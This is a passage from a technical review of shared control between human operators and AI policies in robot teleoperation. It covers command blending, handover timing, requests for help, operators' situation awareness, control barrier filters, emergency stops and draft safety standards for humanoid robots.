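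The system requests the operator's help when a small neural network, using images from the camera on the robot's wrist, estimates that contact is near and the AI's planned movements include opening or closing the gripper. The second condition prevents requests when the hand is only passing an object. The system then suspends the AI's control of the gripper and alerts the operator on the screen and by vibrating the joystick. The operator can also step in at any time by moving the joystick. The network was right on 81.2 per cent of test images, so an attentive operator still has to catch some of the moments it misses.

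During an intervention, the system treats the joystick command as an imperfect measurement of the movement the operator has in mind:

probability of a movement, given the command ∝ probability of the command, given the movement × AI's probability for the movement

The designer sets how much error to assume in the operator's command. The larger the assumed error, the more weight shifts from the operator to the AI.

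In the bottle example, suppose the AI's training makes two routes equally likely, one at 10 cm per second to the left and one at 10 to the right, each with a standard deviation of 2. The operator pushes left at 5, and the designer has assumed a standard deviation of 5 for the command. The formula gives the left route a probability of 97 per cent, and the most likely movement is about 9 cm per second to the left, so the robot clears the bottle. Equal blending would have failed if the AI had picked the right-hand route, because the average of 10 to the right and 5 to the left is only 2.5 to the right.

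This works because the AI already had a left-hand route to offer. If the AI has only the right-hand route, the calculation reduces to the basic rule, with

α = command variance ÷ (command variance + AI variance) = 25 ÷ (25 + 4) = 0.86

and the robot goes right at about 8 cm per second, however clearly the operator pushes left. If the designer had assumed an error of 1 instead of 5, it would go left at 2. Song and colleagues recognise this weakness, and suggest that a future version could detect such conflicts and switch to plain teleoperation.

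*Assistron* only approximates the formula. π0.5 produces each action chunk by starting from random numbers and refining them in steps, and at each step the system nudges them towards the operator's command. The system updates the movement about 15 times a second.

Seventeen novices used the system to rearrange objects on a table to match a picture. They had seven minutes to open a drawer, put a grape in it, put an avocado in a box, and stand a pen and a tube of toothpaste in two cups.

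| | *Assistron* | Joystick alone | AI with spoken instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtasks completed | 91.3% | 96.3% | 13.7% |
| Mean time | 324.5 s | 305.9 s | Ran out of time |

*Assistron* was slightly slower and less successful than the joystick. But with *Assistron*, people had to steer or speak for only 56.5 per cent of the time, and they reported much less mental and physical effort. The people who were slowest with the joystick saved the most time with it. Part of this may be chance, because anyone who had an unusually bad run with the joystick would probably have been faster in another run anyway.

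In one participant's run, the AI picked up the pen, lost sight of the red cup and was about to let go. The planned release triggered a request for help, and the participant guided the pen to the cup. A joystick can't fix every mistake, though. If the AI misunderstands the instruction and heads for the wrong part of the table, small corrections near the gripper come too late.

In a separate test with the grape and the drawer, this method moved the arm along a shorter path than linear blending or the joystick alone. It was also significantly faster than the joystick, but the paper doesn't report a significant time saving over linear blending.

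Chan and Kao (2026), in *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention*, use a different kind of VLA, which generates each movement as a sequence of coded symbols, or tokens. The early tokens describe the broad direction and the later ones add detail. Their system replaces the first few with tokens made from the operator's keyboard command, and the VLA generates the rest. With one token replaced, the arm went to the block the operator intended in 38 per cent of trials, and with two it always did. Replacing more made the path less direct, because the VLA had fewer tokens left to refine it. Seven users raised success from 10.0 to 72.5 per cent on a drawer task, and from 16.7 to 93.8 per cent on an object-swapping task. Both comparisons are with the AI alone, so they don't show whether steering beats ordinary teleoperation.

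### The residual copilot: small corrections to human commands

All these methods need an AI that can attempt the task by itself. Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy*, start from the human command and train a "copilot" to correct it:

executed action = human command + scale × learned correction

The designer sets the scale, which limits how far the copilot can change the command. The human command always counts in full.

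The researchers trained the copilot by trial and error in simulation. This takes far too many attempts for a real person, so they built a simulated operator from less than five minutes of recorded teleoperation. At each step, the simulated operator finds similar moments in the recordings and replays what the person did next, with some random variation. The copilot earned a reward for completing the task and lost points for pressing too hard, tilting the hand or making large corrections.

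The real tasks were fitting a gear among others, screwing a nut onto a bolt and inserting a peg, with clearances under 1 mm. Twelve novices did the gear and peg tasks, and four experienced operators did the nut task. Each person alternated between direct teleoperation and the copilot. The copilot raised success rates on all three tasks, by up to 30 per cent on the nut task, though that result comes from only 20 attempts with each method. It also generally shortened completion times, and people reported less effort and more satisfaction.

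In simulation, performance depended heavily on the match between the copilot and the operator. Each score below measures progress on the task, from 0 to 1, over 1,000 trials.

| Simulated operator | Task | Without copilot | With copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-in used in training | Nut | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Slow to change its commands | Nut | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Near-expert | Nut | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Near-expert | Peg | 0.99 | 0.93 |

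The copilot helped the stand-in operator it had trained with most, and slightly hindered a near-expert who needed little help. The slow operator is the closest any of these three studies comes to testing delay, but it only repeats old commands and doesn't respond to a delayed image.

Sha and colleagues also tried to steer a near-expert AI with the near-expert operator's commands. Working alone, each scored about 0.61 on the nut task, but together they scored 0.28. The drop is a measured example of the bottle problem, in which two competent controllers do much worse when combined.

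The copilot's small corrections still serve a particular goal. The researchers told participants to make the broad movements, let the copilot finish the insertion once the part was near the hole, and expect it to amplify their turns of the nut. In the peg task, the copilot held the hand above the peg and the operator chose when to grasp. This division works because the peg is meant to go in the hole. If an operator only wanted to hold the peg near the hole to inspect it, the same corrections might push the peg in.

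### Who decides under each rule

| Method | What sets the operator's weight | What happens when the operator gives no command |
|---|---|---|
| *SAPS*, takeover | The operator, by touching the controls | The AI has full control |
| *SAPS*, equal blending | The designer, who fixes it at half | The AI has full control |
| *SAPS*, cosine rule | The angle between the two commands | The AI has full control |
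| *Assistron* | The designer's assumed error in the command | The AI has full control, unless it is waiting for help with the gripper |
| Residual copilot | The designer's limit on corrections | The AI has no mode for doing the task alone |

Letting go of the joystick stops the arm in ordinary teleoperation, but under *SAPS* it hands control of the arm to the AI. If an operator working in a kitchen saw a child reach for a glass and dropped the controller in alarm, the robot would therefore start moving on its own.

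The operator's influence over the goal varies too. Under takeover, the operator can move the robot's hand to the mug even if the AI's instruction names the glass, but the AI may head back to the glass as soon as the operator lets go. To change the goal permanently, the operator has to change the instruction. *Assistron* lets them do this by voice at any point.

### When people prefer control to better results

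Some people prefer to keep more control even when more assistance would improve their results. Zhou and colleagues cite an experiment by Gopinath and colleagues in which some of the 17 participants, four of whom had spinal cord injuries, showed this preference.

Zhou and colleagues found the same preference in a man with quadriplegia, who tested *SAPS* at home with large joysticks that he moved with his shoulders. On the real arm, he finished 15.5 per cent sooner with assistance and succeeded just as often. But he ranked teleoperation first, and his workload score rose from 27.5 with teleoperation to between 36.7 and 44.2 with the three rules. He was very experienced with robot arms, had no training with *SAPS* and didn't know which rule was active, so he may have found the arm's behaviour hard to predict. Users of *Assistron* also rated it below the joystick for trust and for how much they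 wanted it, although they found it easier and said they would be more willing to use it again.

The difficulty of the task explains some of the disagreement between studies. Dragan and Srinivasa's students liked aggressive help on hard tasks when the AI was right. On easy tasks they were divided, and some chose timid help because they felt more in control, even though it took slightly longer. Reliability matters as well. *An assigned responsibility system for robotic teleoperation control* describes an informal survey of people who had used a robot to close a valve. More than half most enjoyed controlling the robot themselves while software checked whether each step had succeeded. They ranked full automation last, and some found it frustrating to watch the automation struggle when they couldn't intervene. (More assistance can also weaken people's sense that a movement is their own, as *Levels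 of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* notes.)

Keeping control can take a lot of time. *Exploring Control Authority Preferences in Robotic Arm Assistance for Power Wheelchair Users* cites an expert user of a wheelchair-mounted arm who said that picking up a piece of fruit and bringing it to the mouth could take up to 45 minutes. That person might accept much more help with a meal than with a quick, familiar movement. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, concluded that arbitration should depend on the individual user as well as on the AI's confidence. In the studies of *SAPS*, *Assistron* and the residual copilot, however, the researchers chose the settings, and participants could not adjust the AI's share.

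## When control passes between operator and AI

Traded control depends on the timing of each handover. An operator who takes over too early does work the AI would have managed, while one who takes over too late may find that the robot has already dropped the glass it was carrying. The operator may also fail to notice a handover and wait for the AI to set down the glass when that is now the operator's job.

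The operator can take control, the AI can ask for help, or a separate program can decide which of them has control. To take control when needed, the operator has to notice that the AI is going wrong. To ask for help, the AI must estimate its chance of failing. A separate program needs evidence about the AI's progress and the operator's connection.

### When the operator seizes control

From a distance, a robot that has paused for a good reason looks much like one that is stuck. In *How a Visual Alert Reduced Unnecessary Human Intervention in an Automated Vehicle*, Bogg and Birrell gave people monitoring automated vehicles a timer showing how long a vehicle had been standing still, and a visual alert after 10 seconds. Without the alert, operators were more likely to step in unnecessarily, apparently to be on the safe side.

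The takeover itself can cause an accident. If the robot is holding a glass and the operator takes control with an open hand, a robot that copies the operator's finger positions will open its hand and drop the glass. *Hand-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a system that avoids this with relative mapping, in which the robot's fingers copy changes in the operator's finger positions rather than the positions themselves. The operator can take over fully for a large recovery, or leave the AI in charge and add small corrections. The system also records each intervention and uses it to retrain the AI.

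Operators can also lose track of who has control. VDA, the German car industry's association, has published research on this problem in cars, where it is called "mode confusion" and means that drivers no longer know what their task is. Some of Dragan and Srinivasa's students had the same problem. The two-armed system in *Affective Shared Autonomy* gives the operator a tactile cue through the control handle when the robot steps in. This seems sensible, since an operator watching a gripper may miss an icon at the edge of the screen. But the experiment compared kinds of assistance, so it doesn't show how many unnoticed handovers the cue prevents.

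### When the AI asks for help

*Assistron* requests help at a fixed point, just before the gripper makes or breaks contact. Other systems are designed to request help only when the AI is likely to fail. ThriftyDAgger (2022), which *TEAR* cites as an earlier approach, called in a person when a situation was unfamiliar or risky, and set its thresholds to keep the number of interventions within a limit.

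Conformal prediction sets the threshold according to how many failures the designer is willing to miss. Suppose the designer has recordings of 100 moments when a robot needed help, each with a score for the AI's uncertainty. A designer willing to miss 20 of these moments sets the threshold so that 80 of the scores lie above it. If new situations resemble the recorded ones, the robot will ask for help about 80 per cent of the times it needs it.

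The 2023 system KnowNo applied this method to language models that choose a robot's next step from a short list. If more than one step remained plausible, the robot asked for help. A VLA has no such list, and its errors often build up gradually as the hand drifts off course. *INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) therefore looked for warning signs in the movement commands.

They used π0-FAST, which, like the VLA that Chan and Kao steered, generates movements as tokens. For each token, the VLA assigns a probability to every possible choice. The researchers calculated four measures of uncertainty from these probabilities and trained a small neural network to recognise patterns that came before trouble. One version learned from recordings in which an expert had marked every step where the robot needed help. Another learned only from whether each attempt had succeeded. They compared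 both versions with conformal prediction, which they set to miss at most 20 per cent of the steps that needed help.

| Method | Share of requests that were necessary | Share of necessary requests made |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on marked steps | 80.0% | 78.4% |
| Network trained on outcomes | 85.3% | 18.5% |
| Conformal prediction | 32.3% | 81.8% |

Conformal prediction met its target, but two-thirds of the robot's requests for help were unnecessary. The guarantee covers only cases where the robot should have asked for help and didn't, so a robot that asked at every step would also satisfy it.

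In failed attempts, the network trained on marked steps also made its first request earlier, at about step 5.6 on average, where a step is one action chunk. The network trained on outcomes made its first request at about step 7.9, sometimes after progress had already stalled. But the network trained on marked steps also interrupted successful attempts more, with 0.71 requests per attempt against 0.12. The extra interruptions are probably worth it for a robot carrying wine glasses, but probably not for one folding towels.

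All the methods did worse when objects were unfamiliar or in new places. The guarantee of conformal prediction no longer holds in these situations, because they don't resemble the recorded ones. A robot is also most likely to need help in them. The method also requires a VLA that works purely in tokens, which excludes π0.5, the model used in *SAPS* and *Assistron*.

### Why a confidently wrong policy doesn't ask

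These measures show how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the possible movements. A common one is entropy:

entropy = −(sum of each probability × its base-2 logarithm)

Suppose a clean glass and a used glass stand on the table, and the robot should take the used one. If the policy gives each glass a probability of 50 per cent, the entropy is 1 bit. If it gives one glass 99 per cent, the entropy is 0.08 bits. With a threshold of 0.5 bits, the robot asks for help in the first case and goes ahead in the second, even if the 99 per cent is for the clean glass. This could easily happen if the used glass was always on the left in the training recordings and is on the right today.

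A policy is well calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that it succeeds in about 90 per cent of attempts when it is 90 per cent confident. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, found that VLAs are often miscalibrated. They proposed averaging the confidence over several wordings of the same instruction, and rescaling it to fit past results. Rescaling can correct general overconfidence, but if a policy gives 99 per cent confidence to both a right movement and a wrong one, the two scores will still be equal after rescaling, and no threshold can separate them.

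*CalVLA* (2026) instead trains the VLA's confidence on whether its attempts succeeded. This distinguished failures from successes better than several methods that left the VLA unchanged, but it wasn't clearly better than a simple linear formula applied to the VLA's internal values. The robot's average success rate also fell.

Another option is to have a different model check the policy's plans. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), the policy proposes several movements and a vision-language model judges descriptions of their predicted outcomes. The system uses conformal prediction to decide when that judgment is too uncertain to act on. It can then ask the user what they meant, or request more training for the policy if the policy can't do the task. This could catch the clean glass if the checking model recognises that it is clean, but the robot still won't ask if that model is also confidently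 wrong.

### Asking only when a person can help

A robot's request for help can be justified but useless if the operator can't improve the situation. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, trained a program to account for both how well the robot would do alone and how much an intervention would help. The robot explores difficult terrain by itself, and the operator helps by marking a point on the map for it to walk to.

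The program learned by reinforcement learning from 134 recorded missions in simulation and variations on them. It earned 1 point for each time step in which the robot explored new ground and lost 1 otherwise. When an operator answered a request and the robot then made progress, the reward was

1 + 10 ÷ (1 + e^(−new area explored))

which lies between 6 and 11 points. If nobody answered, the program lost a point if the robot recovered by itself and gained one if it stayed stuck. The program thus learned to ask mainly when the robot was unlikely to progress alone and a person was likely to make a difference.

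A robot that receives help might have recovered without it. To check this, the researchers replayed 40 simulated situations with and without an intervention. The robot explored 7.7 square metres more with the intervention.

Twenty people then supervised a real Spot robot in three ten-minute sessions. They also had to check labels on objects the robot had detected, so they couldn't watch its movements all the time. In one session, they received no alerts. In another, a fixed rule alerted them when the robot had moved less than 4 cm in 12 seconds or explored nothing new in 10 seconds. In the remaining session, the learned program sent the alerts.

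| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

With the learned program, the robot explored 14 per cent more than with the fixed rule, and people received about a third fewer alerts. This is good evidence that the timing of requests matters, at least for novices, who made up most of the group. The time from an alert to renewed progress fell from 14.0 to 11.0 seconds, but this could be due to chance, and trust in the robot didn't differ significantly. More than a third of the learned program's alerts still led to no useful intervention.

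### *TEAR*: a separate program decides

None of these methods accounts for the network. A request for help doesn't help if the operator's commands can't reach the robot, and an operator whose link is failing may be unable to hand control back. *TEAR*, published in October 2026 by researchers at City University of Hong Kong, puts the decision in a program on the robot. The program gives full control to either the operator or a VLA, and can switch in both directions.

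The program uses the delay, jitter and packet loss of the operator's commands as evidence about the link. Its evidence about the task comes from the cameras. A vision-language model compares each picture with pairs of sentences that the designers prepared in advance. For the kitchen robot, one pair might be "the glass is in the rack" and "the glass is on the table". If the picture matches the first sentence with score a and the second with score b, then

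progress = e^(λa) ÷ (e^(λa) + e^(λb))

where λ is a fixed constant of the model. Other pairs indicate whether the gripper is engaged with its target and whether something has gone wrong, such as a glass lying on its side. A fourth measure, stagnation, rises when successive pictures hardly change. A still picture can mean that the robot is stuck or that it has finished, so stagnation is informative only in combination with progress.

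A small neural network then estimates whether a handover is about to happen, giving a score from 0 to 1. It was trained on recordings of an expert switching between teleoperation and the VLA. Its inputs are the robot's joint positions, whether the operator or the VLA has control, and recent evidence about the link and the task.

In *TEAR*, control changes hands when the score reaches 0.40. Before it can change again, the score must fall below 0.30, at least 20 updates must pass (about 0.67 seconds on the real robot), and the score must then return to 0.40. Without the lower threshold and the pause, a score wavering between 0.39 and 0.41 would pass control back and forth many times a second.

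This prevents rapid switching, but two-thirds of a second is far too short for a person to look away and back. An operator who has just lost control may get it back almost at once, so they have to keep watching while the AI works.

The researchers tested *TEAR* on a real robot arm that put yellow toy ducks on a plate. They changed the quality of the command link every eight seconds. At its worst, no commands arrived, and the arm held its last position unless the VLA was in control. They ran ten trials of each method.

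| | Teleoperation only | VLA only | *TEAR* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 100% | 50% | 90% |
| Time under human control | 100% | 0% | 27.4% |
| Mean time of successful runs | 28.3 s | 59.5 s | 63.7 s |

With *TEAR*, the operator steered for roughly 17 seconds per run instead of 28, but each successful run took more than twice as long. *TEAR* would therefore save the operator time only if they could do something else while the VLA was in control. Teleoperation never failed in these trials, so they don't show that *TEAR* can complete tasks that would otherwise fail because of a bad link. The result might have been different if the link had stayed down for minutes.

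The difference between nine successes and five could be due to chance with only ten runs each, although a simulated version of the task gave a similar result, with nine against six. People also supervised the real trials, and they made four handovers by hand, in two of the ten runs, in addition to the 18 the program made itself. If both of those runs would otherwise have failed, the success rate could have been as low as 70 per cent.

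The researchers also tested the network on ten simulated runs that it hadn't learned from, which contained seven expert handovers. Two of its six predictions matched, so it found two of the seven handovers (a recall of 0.286). The best simple rule they tried found three but made 28 predictions. The test was strict because a prediction had to fall within five updates of the expert's switch, or about 0.08 seconds at the simulator's 60 updates a second, and a person's own timing surely varies by more than that.

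A more serious problem is that the visual evidence for when the operator should take over from the AI seems weak. In the real-robot recordings, none of the four visual measures changed by a statistically significant amount before the expert switched from the VLA to teleoperation. The expert presumably noticed something in the VLA's behaviour that the measures didn't capture. *TEAR* has good evidence for when the VLA should take over from the operator, because delay, jitter and packet loss all rose clearly before the expert made that switch.

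### How long people need to regain awareness

An operator called in suddenly has to work out what is happening before they can act well. Researchers call this understanding situation awareness, and divide it into perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and predicting what will happen next. A request comes early enough only if

warning time > time to regain awareness + loop delay + time to make the correction

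A robot carrying a glass can often stop and wait while the operator looks around, unlike a car on a motorway, which covers about 300 metres in 10 seconds. But if the glass is already slipping, no operator can save it, because it will hit the floor within a second.

Most of the measurements come from people sitting in automated cars. In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed people videos of traffic and asked them to reproduce the positions of the cars. Viewers needed 7 to 20 seconds of video to do this well, and at least 20 seconds to judge the other cars' speeds relative to their own.

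People can take control much faster than that. The UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) cites an average of about 3 seconds in one road study. In the department's own experiment, 97 people in driving simulators read, ate or used a phone while the car drove itself, until a signal told them to take over. International rules for automated lane-keeping systems allow 10 seconds for this, and some people took longer. Others took over quickly but kept using their phones. People rarely checked their mirrors, although they were about to drive on a motorway. The time until someone touches the wheel is therefore a poor measure of whether they are ready to drive.

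Longer notice can also slow the first reaction but improve the rest of the takeover. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites a study in which drivers reacted fastest with 3 seconds' notice but most safely with 7. Another study it cites found that awareness was best with 16 to 30 seconds.

Remote operators may need longer still. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* points out that someone who "drops in" on a distant vehicle can't feel it move and sees and hears only part of what a driver would, though they may have extra information from the vehicle's sensors. In *Investigating the Time Required by Remote Drivers to get into the Loop*, Reisinger (2025) tested 47 people who took over vehicles remotely in a simulator. Extra time to observe the scene before taking control helped most when the traffic was complex. Marking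 the video with sensor data also improved their performance.

More information doesn't always help a remote operator. In *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators*, Mutzenich (2022) found that people understood a remote driving scene less well when they had to divide their attention between front and rear views than when they had only the front view. In another of her experiments, people made faster and more accurate decisions with a headset than with a screen. An operator called to the kitchen might likewise do better with one wide view and a marked glass than with six camera feeds.

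### A disconnected cable in São Paulo

The operator can avoid this delay if the person who takes over has been following the work all along. *Clinical application of robotic telesurgery in the Brazilian public health system* (Artifon, Kfouri and colleagues, 2026) describes such a handover during a prostate removal, the first of five remote operations in São Paulo. The surgeon sat at a console about 5 km from the patient, and a second surgeon, able to finish the operation alone, stood by at the bedside.

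Near the end of the operation, a cable at the patient's hospital came loose and cut the console off from the robot. The bedside surgeon took over and finished the last ten minutes or so without difficulty. The patient went home the next day.

Control passed between two people here, with no AI involved, but the case shows that a system like *TEAR* should measure the link where commands reach the robot. The network between the hospitals was working normally, so a monitor on it would have shown a good connection while no commands reached the robot. On its real arm, *TEAR* estimates packet loss from gaps in the commands that arrive, so it should detect a loose cable as readily as a network failure.

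The team had also decided in advance what would justify a handover, who would take over and how the two sites would communicate, and had rehearsed the procedure. They set no numerical limit on delay, leaving the remote surgeon to judge when it was too long. Artifon and colleagues note that one successful handover can't prove that the procedure is safe. This one also came at a convenient time, with most of the operation done and a qualified surgeon beside the patient, whereas a household robot will rarely have a second operator next to it.

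## Safety limits and emergency stops

Because nobody is beside a household robot to take over, it depends on its safety layer, whose limits apply whether a remote operator or the AI is in control. The simplest limits are fixed caps on speed and force. Halving an arm's speed cuts the energy of a collision to a quarter. Other limits depend on position. A workspace limit keeps the hand within a set reach, and a forbidden zone keeps it out of places such as the space above a lit stove. Collision avoidance adds a forbidden zone around each person or object and moves it with them.

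The safety layer has to check the final command, because two safe commands can be dangerous when blended. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) therefore puts its filter after the blending of human and AI commands. If equal blending sends the glass straight at the bottle, such a filter should stop the glass before it hits. But it wouldn't steer the glass around the bottle, so the glass would stay there until the operator or the AI changed course.

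### The control barrier function

A limit that acts only at the edge of a zone acts too late, because an arm needs time to brake. A control barrier function instead limits how fast the remaining distance may shrink. If h is the distance to the zone, the rule is

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

where the designer chooses α, the rate constant. Among all the commands that satisfy the rule, the filter sends the one closest to the command it received. A safe command therefore passes through unchanged.

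If the robot's hand is 0.1 m from a person and α is 2 per second, the hand may approach at no more than 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 m/s. The filter therefore cuts a commanded speed of 0.5 m/s to 0.2 m/s.

| Distance to the person | Highest speed allowed | Speed sent, if the command is 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 m | 0.8 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.25 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.10 m | 0.2 m/s | 0.2 m/s |
| 0.05 m | 0.1 m/s | 0.1 m/s |

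If the operator keeps pushing, the distance shrinks by about 86 per cent every second but never reaches zero. If the person leans towards the hand at 0.3 m/s from 0.1 m away, the rule requires the hand to back off at 0.1 m/s.

Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching*, tested such a filter on a Unitree G1 humanoid. An operator in a headset used a tool on the robot's wrist to work one of two switches on a wall. The filter left the operator's chosen switch out of the protected zones, so the tool could touch that switch but had to stay 5 cm from the other. In each of 12 rounds, the operator also deliberately steered towards the wrong switch, but the tool never touched it. The operator worked the right switch in ten rounds and attributed the two failures to the arm's reach.

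This filter had an α of about 17.5 per second, so it intervened only in the last few centimetres. Intervening this late suits a switch on a wall better than a person, who may move. The filter also relied on a model of the scene built before each set of rounds, so it would not have accounted for someone who walked in later.

### When the guarantee weakens

The guarantee assumes that the measured distance is correct and current, and that the robot moves exactly as commanded. If the camera overestimates every distance by 3 cm, the measured distance is still 3 cm when the hand touches the person, so the filter allows a speed of 0.06 m/s. The designer can prevent this by starting the protected zone at least 3 cm from the body.

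Delay can do more harm. If the distance reading is 0.3 seconds old and the hand approaches at 0.5 m/s, the filter first slows the hand when the reading is 0.25 m, but the true distance is by then 0.10 m. The hand reaches the person about 0.28 seconds later, still moving at 0.22 m/s. *Control Barrier Functionals* (Kiss, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) extended the theory to systems with known delays of this kind.

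*Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) points out that when there is a delay between the filter and the motors, the filter cannot change commands already on their way. It can allow for them by predicting where the robot will be, but any error in the prediction weakens the safety guarantee. The filter should therefore run on the robot, where it can check even a late command against the current surroundings.

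A robot also never follows commands perfectly. In the switch experiment, the commanded position stayed at least 50.00 mm from the protected objects, but the arm lagged slightly and came within 49.04 mm. That error hardly matters with a 5 cm margin. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots*, found much larger ones. In their simulation, the robot weighed 20 per cent more than its controller assumed, and an ordinary barrier filter left about half of the collisions in place. They added a reserve to the rule, which in one dimension gives

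highest speed allowed = α × h − 1 ÷ ε

A smaller ε means a larger reserve. With ε at 30, the hand in the earlier example could approach at 0.17 m/s instead of 0.2 m/s.

The researchers then tested the filter on a real 100 kg humanoid, whose operator repeatedly steered its hand at a box. With ε at 30, the filter kept the hand clear in all four trials. With ε at 50, the hand entered the protected zone in all three trials, by up to 8 cm. The zone was larger than the box, so the hand didn't necessarily hit the box. The guarantee thus depended on a value of ε that the researchers had to find by testing. *Can I join you?* (2026), which applies a barrier filter to a humanoid moving among obstacles, calls the filter a safety intervention and not a guarantee against collision.

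Filters can also get stuck. In one round of the switch experiment, the tool moved past the edge of a protected zone, where the filter's geometry calculation failed. Because the arm then held still, the calculation kept failing for 61 seconds, until the operator ordered the arm back. The delay was harmless beside a disconnected switch, but it would be harmful if the arm were pinning someone to a wall.

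### Why stopping is hard

Cutting the power makes an ordinary factory robot safe, but it makes a balancing humanoid fall over, and a quadcopter 20 m up will hit the ground about two seconds later at roughly 70 km/h.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the three kinds of stop defined in IEC 60204-1, the international standard for machines' electrical equipment. Category 0 cuts the power immediately. Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power. Category 2 stops the machine but leaves the power on. Emergency stops must normally be category 0 or 1, with exceptions where keeping the power on prevents other hazards. A humanoid standing on two feet must either have such an exception or get into a stable position before the power goes off.

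Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, built a stop system for a G1 working beside a conveyor. If anyone pressed the emergency button or broke a light beam across the open side, a safety-rated computer sent the robot a wireless order to halt and stand. The robot also halted if the signal failed. The researchers work for Siemens, which makes much of this equipment. They cut the connection in four ways, three times each, and the robot came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. Twelve successes are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 22 per cent.

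The robot's own movement took up most of the stopping time. A humanoid with one foot in the air usually has to finish the step before it can stand still, and braking too hard can itself cause a fall. Ding and colleagues put the worst case at about 1.1 seconds from broken beam to standstill. The standard for placing light beams assumes that people walk at 1.6 m/s, so someone could cover

1.6 m/s × 1.1 s = 1.76 m

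before the robot had stopped. The whole workspace measured 3 m by 1.5 m.

Established methods can estimate how often the beam, the button and the safety computer will fail. Nobody has such estimates for the robot's balancing software, which has to carry out the stop. Ding and colleagues therefore don't claim that the complete system meets any safety grade.

Whether a stop is safe also depends on when it happens. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a neural network to estimate whether a G1 could stop safely from its current position. They recorded the robot fetching and carrying an object, then triggered simulated stops at many points in the recordings. The stop program always moved the robot to the same upright stance, regardless of its surroundings. Most unsafe stops involved upper-body collisions, and the risk was highest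 while the robot was picking something up or putting it down. A kitchen robot with its arm inside a dishwasher would face a similar risk.

In five new runs of the real robot, the network recognised 94.1 per cent of the unsafe moments, but it also classed 30 per cent of the safe ones as unsafe. Sun and colleagues suggest that accuracy above 99 per cent, which they reached in simulation, is enough for SIL 2, an industrial reliability grade. This claim seems too strong, because the figure comes from a setting that classed 38 per cent of safe moments as unsafe, and the network did worse on the real robot. Ding and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the network, write that such a monitor can't by itself supply the evidence needed for certification.

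### What to do when the link is lost

A robot that has lost its operator needs a safe state it can reach by itself. (Handing control to the AI, as *TEAR* does, keeps the task going but still leaves the question of what to do if the AI fails too.)

| Response | When it works | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hold position | The robot can balance or hover, and nothing nearby is moving | The battery runs down; the robot may block a doorway or keep pressing on something |
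| Sit or kneel | A humanoid has clear floor around it and empty hands | The movement takes time and space, and may trap someone |
| Land | The drone is over clear, level ground | There may be people, traffic or water below |
| Return home | The drone knows its position and has enough battery and a clear route | A wrong position or a new obstacle turns the return into a collision |

Holding position gives the link time to recover, but a robot can do this only while its battery lasts. A drone could reasonably hover for half a minute and then return home, provided it keeps enough charge to land on the way. A humanoid carrying a glass might stand still, put the glass down and then kneel so its motors can safely lose power.

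The best response to a lost link can change from minute to minute, so designers have to choose one in advance for each stage of a task. *Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026) recommends this for factory robots whose permission to act is withdrawn. Armed drones raise a further problem because an enemy may cut the link on purpose.

### Safety standards for balancing robots

Existing standards don't fully cover these machines. According to BSI, the British standards body, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that have to balance actively, the one for industrial robots doesn't cover the risks of moving around, and the one for service robots doesn't apply in factories.

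The main attempt to fill the gap is ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. It covers robots on legs or wheels that could become unstable without power, in workplaces closed to the public. In June 2026 it was still a committee draft. DIN, the German standards body, lists a project begun in January 2026 to adopt it as a European standard. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), a trade-press summary from September, reports that the standard had no publication date, although new European machinery rules apply from 20 January 2027.

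The draft excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel are solely under an operator's control. It therefore wouldn't cover a humanoid that an operator steers around a warehouse by joystick, but it might cover the same robot once an AI began choosing the route, even though the danger of a fall is the same. The draft also excludes flying robots and anything used outside industry, so it wouldn't apply to the robot in the kitchen.

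That robot would come under ISO 13482 instead. The revised edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, covers personal and commercial robots and sets requirements for physical contact with people. It was at the final draft stage in June 2026 and, according to Le Fil Robotique, was still unpublished in September. A third ISO text, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, would set rules common to industrial and service robots, but is only a working draft.

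Prather, in *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, a presentation for the standards organisation ASTM, argues that existing standards leave out both balance and contact with untrained people. In August 2026, China's industry ministry published a draft plan for at least 100 humanoid standards by 2028, some of them on safety, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026).

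### Who may stop the robot, and who may override a limit

A bystander is often the first to notice danger, though the operator may know more about the task. Since a remote stop command may not arrive, the robot should also stop when it loses the operator's signal, as the G1 at the conveyor did. The owner may want to stop a robot that is working safely but is unwelcome in the room. The maker may need to stop every robot of one model after discovering a fault, but a single command could stop thousands of them mid-task, including some on staircases.

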